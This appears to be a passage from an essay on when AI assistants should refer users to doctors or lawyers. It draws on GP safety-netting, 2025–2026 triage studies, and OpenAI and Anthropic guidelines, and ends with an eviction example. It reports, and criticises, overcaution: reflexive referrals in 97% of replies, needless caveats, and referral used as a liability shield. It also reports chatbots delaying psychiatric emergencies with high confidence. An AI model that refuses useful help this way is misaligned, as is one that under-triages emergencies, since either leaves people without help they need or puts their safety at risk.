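In the research that Zhou and colleagues cite, fear-based messages worked better when they also helped people see how to respond. The communication researcher Kim Witte's explanation is that people who feel threatened and see an effective response try to control the danger, while those who see no such response try to control their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. If the man with atrial fibrillation reads only that blood thinners can cause fatal bleeding, the quickest way to ease his fear is to stop taking the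 tablets, which raises his risk of a stroke.

General practitioners (GPs) face a similar problem. They often see an illness early, when a serious one can look like a trivial one, and they send most patients home. To make this safer, they use safety-netting, which the British GP Roger Neighbour made a standard part of the consultation in *The Inner Consultation* (1987). The doctor considers what will happen if the diagnosis is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what to do then. The doctor then tells the patient what to expect, which signs to act on, how soon, and where to go.

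For the man with atrial fibrillation, assuming he lives in England, an assistant could write:

> "You may bruise more easily, and small cuts may bleed for longer. You won't feel the drug preventing a stroke, so feeling well is no reason to stop it. Call 999 at once if your face droops, an arm goes weak, your speech slurs, you vomit blood, or bleeding hasn't stopped after ten minutes of firm pressure. Go to A&E straight away if your stools turn black or you hit your head, even if you feel fine. Ring your pharmacist today about the ibuprofen and your kidney results. If you can't get through by tomorrow evening, call 111. Show this to someone who lives with you, because a stroke could stop you from calling."

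"Consult a doctor" contains only one of these parts, a place to go, and it is often the wrong place. If his stools turned black on a Saturday night, he could follow that advice by booking an appointment for Tuesday, when he might need emergency care that night. He might wait a week to ask a doctor about ibuprofen when a pharmacist could have told him the same day.

A safety net can also be too long. In Hua and colleagues' example of a reply to someone who feels dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 listed a dozen danger signs, then repeated many of them twice, once crediting a US health agency and once crediting the Mayo Clinic. A dizzy person needs a shorter list. A safety net also cannot replace advice that the person needs urgently. No study described here has tested whether people act on a chatbot's safety net, so the case for it rests on its use by doctors and on the research about fear.

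### How often assistants refer people

Assistants already refer almost everyone to a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) reports a July 2025 test of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. A doctor and a psychologist rated 40 of the questions as high in urgency and 77 as low, meaning that online advice was enough at first. Of the models' 908 replies, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional.

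The referrals became more urgent as the questions did, which is encouraging. But the published counts imply that at least 57% of the replies to low-urgency questions explicitly told the person to see a professional, and that GPT-4o gave an urgent referral for at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency questions. Some of those 40 people may have needed only a prompt appointment, but when every reply says "see a doctor", users have to judge how serious their problem is by how soon they are told to go.

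One category in the study, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse, resembles a very small safety net. This was the strongest advice in 19% of DeepSeek V3's replies, nearly twice the share for any other model. The true figures are probably higher, because GPT-4o, which classified the replies, used this category less than the human doctors did, and because any reply that also contained a direct referral went into a higher category. The study did not assess whether the advice was correct.

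Three tests from 2026 show both kinds of triage error. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two patient-facing triage tools on the records of 10,030 hospital emergency patients. The third is Hua and colleagues' test of models without added instructions.

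| | Not urgent enough | Too urgent or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies | 53.8% of routine cases |
| Hua and colleagues, 11 models | 5.9% to 86.3% of urgent cases, depending on the model | 6.5% to 64.2% of cases that needed only self-care or a question |
| Heerschap and colleagues, LLM with a prompt | 13.1% of all patients | 29.5% of all patients |
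| Heerschap and colleagues, LLM with a prompt and added rules | 29.8% of all patients | 27.4% of all patients |

The rows have different denominators, so they can't rank the systems.

The 15 chatbots missed 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, each time by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In many of these cases the chatbot recognised that the person was getting much worse or could no longer protect themselves, but justified the delay by pointing out that the person was not actively suicidal or violent. All 23 answers had high confidence ratings, so the ratings would not have warned anyone. Real users might fare worse, because every test message contained all the relevant facts and the typical one was over 500 words long.

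Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 overstated how urgently care was needed, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. The models Hua and colleagues tested showed the same trade-off. Gemini Flash Lite failed to recommend urgent care in only 5.9% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 64.2% of the cases that did not yet call for it. The figures for Gemini Pro were 45.1% and 6.5%.

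A chatbot's maker can choose a point on this trade-off and sometimes improve the trade-off itself. The 15 chatbots ranked the psychiatric cases in similar orders but used different cutoffs between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy rose without more missed emergencies, even on reworded messages about the same cases. It is unknown whether the adjustment would work on new cases.

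In Heerschap and colleagues' test, the tool with stricter rules added gave the same urgency level every time it saw a case, but it was wrong more often than the simpler tool. It placed 45.1% of the most urgent patients at the third of five levels or lower. The simpler tool also ranked most of these patients too low, but nearly always by a single level. All the patients had already come to hospital, so the test didn't measure how often either tool would wrongly tell people at home to stay there.

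### Developers' written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. One was to "provide information without giving regulated advice". Businesses that build on the models could change that rule, but ordinary users could not. Expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions were only guidelines, which a model could set aside when the context suggested it.

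The line between information and advice is hard to draw in practice. Telling a man on blood thinners that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely counts as information, but he needs the advice to ask about another painkiller today.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of the company's goals. That goal could favour a referral whether or not it helps the user. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

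OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value is to strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI wants its models to raise consequences a user has overlooked, but not to treat a guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Referral is often a difficult case, and Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious.

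OpenAI's usage policies are rules for its customers, not its models. In October 2025 the company banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that people could still ask ChatGPT for legal, medical and financial advice and that the change was mainly an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes the wording as a way of shifting responsibility to users.

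OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The ban now applies to people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, which makes it clearer that a tenant may ask about her own eviction. OpenAI also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas including housing, law and medicine. If the tenant has an AI agent that can file court papers, a person has to check the papers before the agent files them.

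Under the constitution Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge doubt where it is relevant and convey neither more nor less certainty than it has. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and it counts needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. Whatever instructions a business has given, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

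Both companies therefore want their models to be honest about uncertainty and to leave decisions to users. Anthropic warns more directly against excessive caution, while OpenAI's February 2025 rule limited regulated advice, and a model could most easily follow it by referring people elsewhere. The rules described here don't specify how likely an error must be before a model mentions it, or what a model should do when the user has no professional to consult. The models have to judge when a caveat is needless and when a referral is useful.

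### Whether referral is the only safe default

Supporters of routine referral can cite most of the evidence so far. Lay users overlook errors, models fail to recognize emergencies, and an assistant can't examine anyone or take responsibility for the result. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Government, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

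Referring the user is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance that the problem is serious, *H* is the harm of missing it, and *B* is the burden of an unnecessary visit. If the chance is 1 in 200 and missing the illness is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, *p* × *H* is five times *B*, so the assistant should refer the user.

Critics can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. A visit might cost ten times as much for someone who would lose a day's pay and owe a large bill, and the same referral would then not be worthwhile. The formula also assumes that the person will go. Reis cites a national survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask ChatGPT about their health, and a referral prevents no harm if they can't follow it.

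The other objection is that people learn to ignore referrals when they see them constantly. This is plausible, because users can't tell which problems are serious from advice that appears in 97% of replies. Hua and colleagues cite research in which clinicians override many of the alerts they receive, but none of these studies followed chatbot users to see whether they stop noticing referrals.

An eviction case tests both positions. Suppose a tenant finds papers taped to her door on Friday evening that give her until Thursday to respond. She asks an assistant whether she has to leave.

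An assistant has good reasons to send the tenant to a lawyer. Housing law varies from place to place, and a landlord's notice has different consequences from a court summons. A lawyer might also find a defect in the papers that she wouldn't think to mention. If an assistant confidently drafted her defence under another region's law, it could do serious damage, and she probably wouldn't notice the error.

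But "consult a lawyer" alone could also cost her the home. She may not be able to afford one, or may spend six days looking for one and miss the deadline, after which a court may be able to decide the case without hearing from her. A better reply would include a referral and a plan in case it fails:

> "Please don't move out before you've had advice. Who sent the papers, your landlord or a court, and where do you live? If they're from a court, treat Thursday as a firm deadline. On Monday morning, ring the court office and ask how to file a response and whether you can avoid the fee. Then ring a legal aid office or tenants' advice service, and tell them about the deadline first. If nobody has been able to help by Wednesday morning, file a response yourself. I can help you fill in the form, but I may not spot every defence you have. If the landlord changes the locks or you get more papers,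 ring the advice service again that day."

In this reply, the assistant asks for two facts, makes the urgent advice conditional on one of them, and gives her a fallback. It relies on the date printed on the papers, which the court office can confirm, rather than on its memory of the law. The same approach could suit a saver with a pension transfer deadline, although nobody has tested it in legal or financial cases.

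So referral is a sound default when a professional can do something the assistant can't and the user can reach one in time. If the tenant replies that legal aid has no appointments until next month, repeating the referral would be useless. The assistant should then help her more fully with the response, tell her which parts a lawyer would normally check, and make sure she files it by Thursday.
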